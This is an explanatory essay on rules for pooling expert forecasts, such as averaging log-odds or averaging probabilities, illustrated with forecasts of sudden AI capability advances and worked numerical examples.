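# How pooled forecasts treat unlikely, sudden advances in AI

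## What it means to pool forecasts of a sudden AI advance

Pooling forecasts means combining several people's probabilities for an event into a single probability. Research institutes do this when they publish what "experts" expect, and forecasting websites do it when they show one probability for a question. The formula used is called the pooling rule. Most rules give nearly the same answer when forecasters roughly agree. But experts disagree widely about sudden advances in artificial intelligence, and the choice of rule can then matter more than anything else in the calculation.

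In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 as among the hardest in mathematics and offers $1 million for solving each. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) puts the top tenth of forecasts at 95% and the bottom tenth at 10%. The headline figure of 60% was the median, or middle forecast. LEAP could just as easily have published an average. Murphy and colleagues use averages for two other questions, in which each expert split 100% among several scenarios, because averages, unlike medians, always add up to 100%.

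LEAP is an expert panel, meaning that its organisers pick people for their knowledge of a subject and ask them for probabilities. In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. The forecasting site Metaculus (2026), for example, has a season of weekly questions with $5,000 in prizes. It also keeps long-running questions open, such as isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), on which the pooled forecast of 230 people stood at 38% in November 2025. Superforecasters are people whom organisers choose for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Onlookers read the price as a probability, so the trading pools the forecasts. Kalshi and Polymarket are two of the best-known markets. Alexander (2026),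 in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes 2026 as the year when such markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry.

### Odds, scores and calibration

A probability p runs from 0 to 1. The odds are p/(1−p), the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are about −1.39 for a probability of 20%, zero for 50%, and about +1.39 for 80%.

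The log-odds scale stretches both ends of the probability scale. Going from 50% to 51% moves the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% moves them by 0.70. Both are changes of one percentage point, but the second doubles the fair price of a bet on the event.

The Brier score and the log score are two common ways to grade a forecast once the outcome is known, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 1.61 if the event happens and 0.22 if it doesn't.

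Brier and log scores can differ sharply in how they rate forecasts of rare events. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 0% would have an infinite log score. So when a pooling rule pushes a low probability even lower and the event happens, the log score can get much worse while the Brier score barely changes.

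Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 10% on a hundred occasions is perfectly calibrated at 10% if ten of the events happen. A single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated, and judging calibration at low probabilities takes a long run of forecasts. Someone whose 1% forecasts are exactly right still has a 37% chance of seeing none of the events happen in a hundred independent forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of a much larger sample, about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which pooled forecasts generally matched event rates but showed systematic bias in some high-stakes areas.

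### Three things people call a discontinuity

A capability jump is an AI advance that arrives much earlier, or is much larger, than the earlier trend implied. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a survey of the history of technology by the research group AI Impacts, proposes measuring such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It adds the label "robust" where the researchers judged the old trend clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

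Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a break in a trend. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to roughly twice over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

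Most breaks are less clean, because their size depends on which trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against a straight-line or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's ships, which Grace uses as a stand-in for ships in general, had grown along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which steepens towards a vertical line. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early. Two forecasters who fitted different curves to the same data could disagree about whether anything surprising had happened.

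AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 trends. Twenty had at least one of ten years or more, and twelve had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large robust discontinuities. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so these figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general. Two AI trends in the collection contain no discontinuity of more than ten years. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Even AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012, did not produce a discontinuity of that size, though the earlier trend was based on only two years of data.

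A forecaster could get very different base rates from this record, depending on whether they count discontinuities by year or by data point. Each trend averaged 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year, which gives about a 1% chance over a decade. AI Impacts also reports that 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities. At that rate, a measure that gets one new point a year would have about a 13% chance of at least one such discontinuity in ten years, if the points are independent. Many AI benchmarks get new records more often than once a year.

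Some of the entries in that table also reflect a smooth trend crossing a fixed threshold more than a deep break in progress. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts scores their flight as a 351-year discontinuity in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Aircraft had been improving steadily for sixteen years, but none of that progress affected the Atlantic record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop, and then all of it showed up at once. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' 1903 machine, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Someone watching the smooth trend can see the crossing coming, a point Grace makes about the first intercontinental missiles, which had to travel very fast to cross an ocean at all.

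Many AI forecasting questions involve a threshold. For example, Murphy and colleagues treat a score of 90% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as saturation of the benchmark, and 23% of their experts had a median forecast at or above that level for 2030. Forecasters who disagree on a question like this disagree largely about how fast scores will rise, and every new model provides another data point.

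Forecasters have no trend line to extend when they predict the proof of a famous conjecture. Nobody had 40% of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis one year and 60% the next. The conjecture dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and within a day two organisations that work on machine-checked mathematics had endorsed it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Forecasters can chart how well AI does on other mathematics, but they have to judge whether those charts are relevant to a problem of this kind. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP work, answered "I don't know" when he considered this question in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional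 Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Base rates are not much more reliable. One of the seven Millennium problems had been solved 25 years after the prize was set up. At a constant rate of one per 25 years, the chance of at least one more solution in the fifteen years to 2040 is about 45%. Mayland objects that the problems are far older than the prize, at around a century on average, and at one solution per century the same calculation gives about 14%. Neither calculation takes AI into account. LEAP records that many of the low forecasters relied on this history, while the high forecasters mostly ignored it or argued that AI makes it less relevant. Many of the high forecasters relied instead on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

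Pooling also assumes that everyone is forecasting the same event, but on trendless questions the detailed rules can lead forecasters to answer different questions. LEAP's question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without the AI. The Clay rules require at least two years between publication and recognition, which is why Mayland gave 2% for the end of 2027 but 40% for 2030. A panellist who had not read the rules was in effect forecasting when the mathematics would be done, rather than when the institute would recognise it. Solutions have already arrived ahead of recognition. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's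 agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

### Ten forecasts and four answers

LEAP's experts spread themselves across the whole range. The awkward case for pooling is a lopsided one, in which most of the panel gives an event 1% or 2% and one or two people give it something far higher. A forecast that only a small minority holds, far from what most of the panel says, is a tail view. Take ten invented forecasts for some capability jump:

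0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 30%, 60%

The 30% and the 60% are the tail views. Four pooling rules turn this sample panel into four quite different probabilities.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result | About one chance in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The fifth and sixth forecasts are both 2% | 2% | 50 |
| Average of log-odds | The mean of the ten log-odds is −3.37; turn it back into a probability | 3.3% | 30 |
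| Average of probabilities | The forecasts add up to 105.5%; divide by ten | 10.6% | 9 |
| Average of log-odds, extremized from 50% by a factor of 1.5 | −3.37 × 1.5 = −5.06; turn it back into a probability | 0.6% | 160 |

The average of probabilities is their ordinary mean, called the linear pool in the literature. Averaging log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and the result is then converted back into a probability. Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from a reference point, usually 50%, by multiplying its log-odds distance from that point by a factor above 1. Since 50% has log-odds of zero, here that means multiplying the pooled log-odds of −3.37 by 1.5.

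The four answers come from the same ten people, but the highest is about seventeen times the lowest. If the event happens, the average of probabilities (10.6%) gets a log score of 2.25 and the extremized figure (0.6%) gets 5.07, where lower is better, so the average is better by 2.82. If the event doesn't happen, the average is worse by about 0.105. The expected scores are equal when the event has a probability of 0.105/(0.105 + 2.82), or 3.6%. Over many panels just like this one, the average would therefore score better than the extremized figure if more than about one event in 28 happened.

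## The case for averaging log-odds

Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends averaging log-odds unless there is a specific reason to use another rule. In the two large comparisons Sevilla knew of, the rule had beaten both the average of probabilities and the median. Sevilla also argues that it makes good use of extreme forecasts, and that a panel pooled this way revises its view as a single rational person would. Builders of AI forecasting systems use the rule too. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which studies how to combine forecasts from several language models, includes it among four classical baselines. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) averages the log-odds of its own repeated attempts at a question, which its developers justify on empirical rather than formal grounds.

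### The formula

For n forecasters who give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the calculation has two steps:

L = [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))] / n

pooled probability = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

This version gives everyone equal weight. An organiser who trusts some forecasters more can use unequal weights that add up to 1. On the sample panel, the log-odds are:

| Forecast | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
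|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds of each | −5.29 | −4.60 | −3.89 | −3.48 | −2.94 | −0.85 | +0.41 |

The ten log-odds add up to −33.72, so L is −3.37 and the pooled probability is 3.3%, as given earlier. Without the 30% and 60% forecasts, the other eight would pool to 1.5%, so those two roughly double the result.

Log-odds are a natural scale for pooling forecasts because they measure evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. So if panel members start from the same probability and then see different evidence, each person's log-odds equal the shared starting log-odds plus the strength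 of that person's evidence. The average of their log-odds is then the forecast of an imaginary expert who started from the same probability and saw evidence of average strength, as the computer scientist Eric Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*.

Neyman says that whether to average forecasters' evidence or add it up depends on how much it overlaps. Suppose two people start at 50% and each moves to 80%. Averaging their log-odds gives 80%, which is right if they both read the same report. If their evidence is independent, each has grounds for multiplying the odds by 4, so together the odds should be 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average is still 80%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) use these numbers in *Every pooling rule has its world* to show how far an average can fall short.

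Tammet and colleagues also worked out when averaging log-odds is exactly right for two sources. It is right, for example, when both repeat the same evidence, or when they have independent evidence but each overstates its log-odds by a factor of two, since halving the sum cancels the exaggeration. The rule can also combine whole probability distributions. If one test run has 12 failures in 20 tasks and another has 18, pooling the resulting distributions for the failure rate gives the same result as a single run with 15 failures in 20.

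None of this fits the sample panel very well. Ten people who saw the same evidence and read it the same way wouldn't range from 0.5% to 60%, and ten people with independent evidence would each have to exaggerate its strength tenfold for the average to be correct. Averaging log-odds makes more sense as a cautious default for a panel whose members share much of their evidence. Organisers who think the evidence is more independent than that usually extremize the result.

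### What an extreme forecast may reveal

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The average of the probabilities is 5.05%. If the second forecaster lowered their estimate tenfold, to 0.01%, that average would barely change, to 5.005%. Averaging log-odds instead would lower the pooled forecast from 1.0% to 0.3%. Sevilla argues that someone who says 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 may know something important, and that a pooling rule shouldn't discard that information.

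Neyman illustrates the same idea with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it a probability of 0.04%, with 49.98% for each of the others. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have nearly proved that the monster is under the third bed, but averaging their probabilities for that bed still gives 49.98%. Logarithmic pooling, the version of log-odds averaging for several outcomes, gives about 94.6%. The improvement depends on pooling all three outcomes together. If the experts were asked only whether the monster is under the third bed, both would answer 49.98%, and averaging their log-odds would also give 49.98%.

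Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) argues against averaging log-odds, but a commenter on the post built a simulation in which it did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. In it, evidence about an event arrives gradually, and the event's probability drifts away from 50%. Each expert sees the evidence at one random moment, without knowing how early or late that moment is. Experts who look later know more and tend to make more extreme forecasts, so it helps to give extreme forecasts more influence, as averaging log-odds does. Mennen accepted that the model gave compelling reasons why averaging log-odds did better.

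The starting point of 50% matters a lot because evidence moves a forecast away from its starting point, which for a capability jump may be closer to 1%. Mennen illustrates this with twenty coin flips. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence 10%. The expert who said 10% is the one claiming to know something unusual about the coin, even though one in a million looks more extreme. For that sequence, averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 3,000, while averaging the probabilities gives 5%.

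In the sample panel, the 0.5% forecaster has moved only 0.7 in log-odds from a starting point of 1%, while the 60% forecaster has moved 5.0. If extreme forecasts are a sign of extra information, the forecasters who expect the jump are the most likely to have it.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

When news arrives, a panel can update its forecast in two ways. Each member can revise their own forecast before the organiser pools them again, or the organiser can apply Bayes' rule to the old pooled figure. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both methods give the same result. Albert Madansky (1964), in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, proposed this as a standard of group rationality, under which the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

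Two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, or odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. They then see a result that both consider nine times more probable if the event is coming than if it isn't. Their odds become 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, or probabilities of 50% and 90%.

| Order | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 25%, then 75% | 30%, then 79% |
| Update, then pool | 50% and 90%, then 75% | 50% and 90%, then 70% |

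The two routes agree for log-odds because the news adds the same amount, 2.20, to each forecaster's log-odds and therefore to the average. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, only logarithmic pooling has this property. For a yes-or-no event, logarithmic pooling means averaging the log-odds, with equal or unequal weights. Genest, McConway and Schervish later described every formula that has the property in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

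More than one method makes a group behave like a Bayesian, although Sevilla says that only the average of log-odds does. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call it arguably the most natural such method, but not the only one. For a yes-or-no event, the median also has this property if the panel has an odd number of members. Multiplying everyone's odds by nine leaves their order unchanged, so the middle odds are also multiplied by nine. External Bayesianity is therefore an argument against a fixed-weight average of probabilities, but it doesn't help in choosing between the average of log-odds and the median.

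Mennen objects that the property isn't even desirable, because new evidence should also change how much the panel trusts each forecaster. Suppose the result in the example above had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The 10% forecaster would have given the result an 18% chance of appearing, and the 50% forecaster would have given it a 50% chance. Because the second forecaster's probability for the result was almost three times as high, Mennen thinks that forecaster should now get more weight.

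Adjusting the weights in proportion changes the outcome of the test. The two forecasters now get weights of 0.26 and 0.74, and the weighted average of their updated probabilities is 79%, the same as when the organiser averages the probabilities first and updates afterwards. So averaging probabilities is consistent if the weights respond to the evidence. Averaging log-odds with the new weights gives 83%, which no longer matches the 75% from pooling first.

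Sevilla replied that evidence about the forecasters should change their weights, but that pooling doesn't provide any. Mennen answered that the news does, because the forecasters had given it different probabilities. Mennen's argument is stronger when forecasters hold rival models and only one can be right, and Sevilla also recommends averaging probabilities when models have mutually exclusive assumptions. Equal weights are easier to defend when forecasters disagree because they have seen different information, since being surprised by news is then only weak evidence of bad judgement.

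External Bayesianity also covers only news that every forecaster sees and interprets alike. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) contrasts it with a requirement for evidence that reaches just one person, and credits the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List with showing that such private evidence calls for multiplying forecasts instead of averaging them. Suppose one of the sample panel's ten members hears about an unpublished result with a likelihood ratio of nine. Averaging log-odds raises the pooled forecast from 3.3% to 4.1%, but would have raised it to 24% if all ten had heard about the result. An employee of an AI company who knows about an unreleased model could have private evidence of this kind.

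### A pooling rule for every scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier and log scores are both proper. Neyman and Roughgarden showed that each proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events has a matching pooling rule. The log score matches the average of log-odds, and the Brier score matches the average of probabilities.

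The match comes from a game in which you have forecasts of 10% and 50%, know nothing else about the subject, and receive a score for the forecast you report. One strategy is to pick one of the two forecasters at random and copy them. The matching pooling rule gives the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over that strategy, whether or not the event happens.

| Score (lower is better) | Report | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
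|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | A random pick, on average | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Log | A random pick, on average | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Log | 25% | 1.39 | 0.29 |

Whether or not the event happens, the improvement is 0.04 under the Brier score and 0.11 under the log score. The reason lies in the difference between a forecaster's score if the event happens and their score if it doesn't. Under the log score, this difference equals the forecaster's log-odds. Under the Brier score, it is 2p − 1, which is linear in the probability p. The matching rule averages these differences across the panel, so the pooled forecast has the same difference as the random pick has on average, and beats it by the same amount in both cases. Any other report would do worse in one of them.

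Neyman and Roughgarden see the choice of score as a value judgement about how much small differences in probability matter near 0% and 100%, and suggest applying the same judgement to pooling. People who care about the difference between a small chance and a tiny one would then average log-odds.

On a lopsided panel, though, this guarantee can mean a much worse score if the unlikely event happens. The sample panel's average of log-odds, 3.3%, beats the log score of a randomly chosen member by 0.11 whether or not there is a jump. The average of probabilities, 10.6%, beats it by only 0.03 if there is no jump but by 1.27 if there is one. Averaging log-odds therefore scores 0.08 higher without a jump and 1.16 lower with one. Anyone who thinks events like this happen more than about 6% of the time should expect a better log score from the average of probabilities.

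Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, studied a family of averages that includes both rules. They proved that every average from the geometric mean to the ordinary mean does at least as well on the log score as the panel's members do on average, whatever the outcome. Averages outside that range can do worse. The geometric mean, which for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to averaging log-odds, is the most pessimistic rule with this guarantee.

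### How one forecaster can pull the pool down

Changing a single forecast on the sample panel can have very different effects:

| Change | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| The 60% forecaster moves to 95% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| The 0.5% forecaster moves to one in a million | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| The 0.5% forecaster moves to zero | 0% | 10.5% |

If the forecaster at 60% moves to 95%, from thinking a jump is more likely than not to being almost sure of it, the pool rises by less than a percentage point. The pool falls by more than half if the forecaster at 0.5%, who was already confident that there would be no jump, moves to one in a million. The 60% forecaster would then have to move to 99.99% to bring the pool back to 3.3%.

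Averaging log-odds is symmetrical around 50%, so a forecast of 99.9999% would raise the average as much as a forecast of one in a million would lower it. But someone can be convinced that a jump is coming and still stop at 95%, which is 2.9 away from 50% in log-odds, while one in a million is 13.8 away. A sceptic can easily reach one in a million by forgetting to allow for the chance that their calculation is wrong.

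Mennen points out that this effect has no limit, because log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity. If the lowest forecaster on the sample panel went below about one in 40 million, the pooled figure would be under 1%, lower than any of the other nine forecasts. When probabilities are averaged instead, one member of a panel of ten can move the result by at most ten percentage points. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), a study of pooling AI forecasts, also notes that logarithmic pooling is sensitive to probabilities near zero. Critics find this sensitivity especially worrying when the pooled figure will guide a high-stakes decision.

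A forecast of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so it forces the pooled forecast to zero even if the other nine forecasters all say 99%. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% under the log score, because pooling one of each would mean adding minus infinity to plus infinity. An organiser can instead replace zeros with a small number, but the pooled forecast then depends on the number chosen. If the lowest forecaster on the sample panel said zero, replacing it with 0.1% would give a pooled forecast of 2.8%, and replacing it with one in a million would give 1.4%.

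Sevilla advises dropping badly calibrated outliers before averaging log-odds, or using the median if that isn't possible. This is hard for capability jumps, because checking anyone's calibration at such low probabilities takes many resolved forecasts. An organiser choosing whether to drop the lowest forecast or the 60% will usually have to guess which is the mistake.

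## The case for averaging probabilities

An organiser who can't tell which member of a panel is mistaken could treat every member as equally likely to be right. The pooled forecast is then the ordinary average of their probabilities. Alex Mennen has defended this rule as a better quick default than averaging log-odds, and the philosopher Toby Ord has defended it as the better choice of the two for many decisions.

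Each member of the sample panel contributes a tenth of their forecast to the average of 10.6%. The 60% forecaster contributes 6 percentage points and the 30% forecaster contributes 3, while the other eight contribute about 1.6 between them. Even if all eight lowered their forecasts to zero, the average would still be 9%, so two people out of ten can keep the pooled forecast high whatever the others believe. Whether that is good depends on why the two disagree with the rest.

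### One right model among ten

Mennen's main argument in *Average probabilities, not log odds* is about a panel with one good expert, whose probabilities are calibrated and use all the available information. The other members add nothing useful, and nobody can identify the good expert, even after seeing the forecasts.

Let Mᵢ be the statement that forecaster i has the right model, and let pᵢ be that forecaster's probability for the event E. Exactly one of the n statements is true, so the law of total probability gives:

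P(E) = P(M₁) × P(E | M₁) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(E | Mₙ)

P(E) = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n

The second line follows because every forecaster is equally likely to be right, so each P(Mᵢ) is 1/n, and because the event has probability pᵢ if forecaster i is right. This is the mixture argument, and under its assumptions the average of the probabilities is the correct answer.

People who otherwise prefer averaging log-odds accept averaging probabilities when one estimate is correct and nobody knows which. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt put his chance of coming to favour it in all cases below 1%, but agreed that it is exactly right in this one. Sevilla makes the same exception for models that can't both be right.

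The weights don't have to be equal. An organiser might give less weight to people who forecast dramatic events, thinking they are less likely to have the right model. But it would take a lot of distrust to lower the pooled forecast from 10.6% to the 3.3% that averaging log-odds gives. The two high forecasters, who make up a fifth of the panel, would need a combined weight of about 3%. The organiser would have to think each of the eight low forecasters was seven or eight times as likely to be right as either high forecaster. A combined weight of 5% would give a pooled forecast of 4.1%.

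The argument's weak point is its assumption that exactly one panel member is right. Experts usually share much of their evidence, and each may have part of the truth. It's also possible that nobody on the panel has the right model, in which case the derivation doesn't apply.

Averaging can also be right when the forecasts summarise separate data. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people who each watch different coin tosses and then forecast the next one. If the samples are large and equal in size, the average of the two forecasts is close to the forecast someone would make after seeing all the tosses. The same would hold for base rates. If one forecaster finds 2 sudden breaks in 100 past technology trends and another finds 10 in a different 100, the combined record is 12 in 200, or 6%. The average of 2% and 10% is also 6%, while averaging the log-odds gives 4.5%.

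### What one jump implies about the next

Accepting the mixture argument has a surprising consequence. Suppose the sample panel also forecasts a second capability jump, and each member gives it the same probability as the first and considers the two independent. If the first jump then happens, no member has a reason to revise their forecast for the second, so the average of log-odds stays at 3.3%.

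But an organiser who thinks one of the ten models is right should now reweight the forecasters, as Mennen recommends after any news. The 60% forecaster's chance of being right rises from 10% to 57%, and the 30% forecaster's rises to 28%. The weighted average for the second jump is now 43%. If the first jump had not happened, the average would have fallen only to 6.7%.

In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew treat it as a defect that averaging can make two events look related when every forecaster considers them unrelated. In their example, Bill gives a coin a 25% chance of landing heads and rain a 70% chance, while Sue gives 60% and 40%. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Multiplying their average for heads by their average for rain gives a 23.4% chance of both, but averaging their own forecasts for the pair gives 20.75%. If Bill and Sue accept the prices from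 both methods as fair, a bookmaker can buy some bets at each set of prices and take $52.50 from them for every $1,000 at stake, whatever happens.

The mixture argument can answer this objection. If either Bill or Sue has the right model, heads is evidence that it's Sue, who also thinks rain is less likely. The coin and the weather are then related from the organiser's point of view, even though neither Bill nor Sue thinks so, and 20.75% is the only fair price. The bookmaker can exploit the organiser only if the organiser keeps treating the coin and the weather as unrelated. Elkin and Pettigrew also point out that geometric pooling fails their test, so this objection wouldn't be a reason to switch to log-odds.

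### Probabilities that add up

Mennen's second argument concerns questions with several possible answers. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The forecasts are symmetrical, so each outcome should get a third, which is what averaging the probabilities gives. Averaging the log-odds of each outcome separately gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%.

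An organiser can rescale the three figures so that they add up to 100%. Mennen objects that the forecast for the first outcome then depends on what else the organiser asked. That forecast is 32.5% if the experts considered only that outcome and 33.3% if they considered all three, and the organiser could have predicted the increase before hearing the extra answers. Averaging probabilities avoids this because, as Elkin and Pettigrew explain, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

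Sevilla at first counted the example against log-odds but later withdrew the concession, arguing that merging outcomes isn't a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. The inconsistency can be small in practice. Suppose the sample panel's jump could come from either of two laboratories, but not both, and every forecaster splits their probability equally between them. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.55% for each laboratory, or 3.1% in total, compared with 3.3% for the jump as a whole. That difference is much smaller than the one between 3.3% and 10.6%.

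### Deciding whether to gamble

Ord's case is based on how people use pooled forecasts. Suppose you can have 10 for certain or take a gamble that pays 500 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. As in Sevilla's example, one expert gives the event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth 25.25 on average, so you should take it. If you average the log-odds instead, you get 1.04%, the gamble is worth only 5.2, and you should refuse it.

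Now suppose the sceptical expert says 0.0000001%, or one in a billion.

| Sceptic's forecast | Prize | Expected value, averaging probabilities | Expected value, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 25.25 | 5.2 |
| 0.0000001% | 500 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.0000001% | 500,000 | 25,000 | 5.3 |

In one example, you can take a certain 10 or gamble on winning 500,000. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success, while a sceptic gives it a far lower one. If the sceptic's probability is low enough, someone who averaged the experts' log-odds would take the certain 10. Ord finds this crazy, and thinks you should take the gamble however low the sceptic's probability is.

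Averaging probabilities works here because expected value is proportional to probability. The original gamble is worth 50 by the first expert's forecast and 0.5 by the sceptic's. Those values average 25.25, which is also the gamble's value if you average the probabilities first. So if you think either expert could be right, you can average before or after working out the gamble's value. Mennen makes a similar point about important decisions. If one expert says 1% or 3% and another says something far lower, the possibility that the higher forecast is right matters much more than exactly how low the other one is.

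One reply to Ord, similar to Sevilla's argument about extreme forecasts, was that a calibrated forecaster would almost never give such a tiny probability without an excellent reason. Ord answered that scientific experts often build a model, calculate a probability of one in a trillion and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

The high forecast can also be wrong. A commenter on Mennen's post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine correctly say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, and anyone who acts on it will waste a lot of money on tickets. Another commenter replied that the same ten estimates could arise when there is good reason to listen to the minority. Suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate the odds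 from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus. An organiser can't tell these cases apart from the numbers alone, and has to know how people arrived at them.

Lottery odds can be calculated, so it is easy to dismiss someone who puts the chance of winning at 1 in 10. Nobody can calculate the chance of a capability jump that way, so an organiser who wants to ignore the forecaster who says 60% needs some other reason to think the forecast is a blunder.

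### When averaging probabilities misleads

Ord also gives an example in which averaging probabilities works badly. Two experts estimate an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, and you want to know how long it will last. If the annual risk is constant, the expected lifespan in years is one divided by that risk.

| Method | Annual risk | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 5.05% | 19.8 years |
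| Average the log-odds | 1.04% | 96 years |
| Work out each expert's lifespan, then average | 0.198% (implied) | 505 years |

Ord thinks averaging log-odds gives a more sensible answer here than averaging probabilities, but prefers to average the lifespans. The institution should last 10 years if the 10% expert is right and 1,000 years if the 0.1% expert is right, which gives an average of 505 years.

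The mixture argument still holds in this example, but it has to be applied to the quantity that matters. If either expert could be right, a 5.05% risk is correct for the first year but not for later years, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the expert who said 0.1%. After 20 years of survival, the risk for the following year would fall to about 1.2%.

Ord combines the two effects in a story about a holiday rental. One surveyor says the building has a 50% chance of collapsing each night, and another says the chance is practically zero. You shouldn't sleep there tonight, yet the expected number of nights before it collapses is enormous.

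The same problem can arise when people forecast a capability jump year by year. If two forecasters give it 10% and 0.1% a year, and each treats the years as independent, their forecasts for a decade are 65% and 1%, which average 33%. Averaging the annual figures first and applying the resulting 5.05% to each of the ten years gives 40%. Averaging log-odds doesn't solve this. Sevilla acknowledges in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* that none of the current rules gives consistent answers when people convert between annual and longer-term probabilities. It is safest to ask for forecasts over the period that the decision depends on and average those.

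### Why an average is too close to the middle

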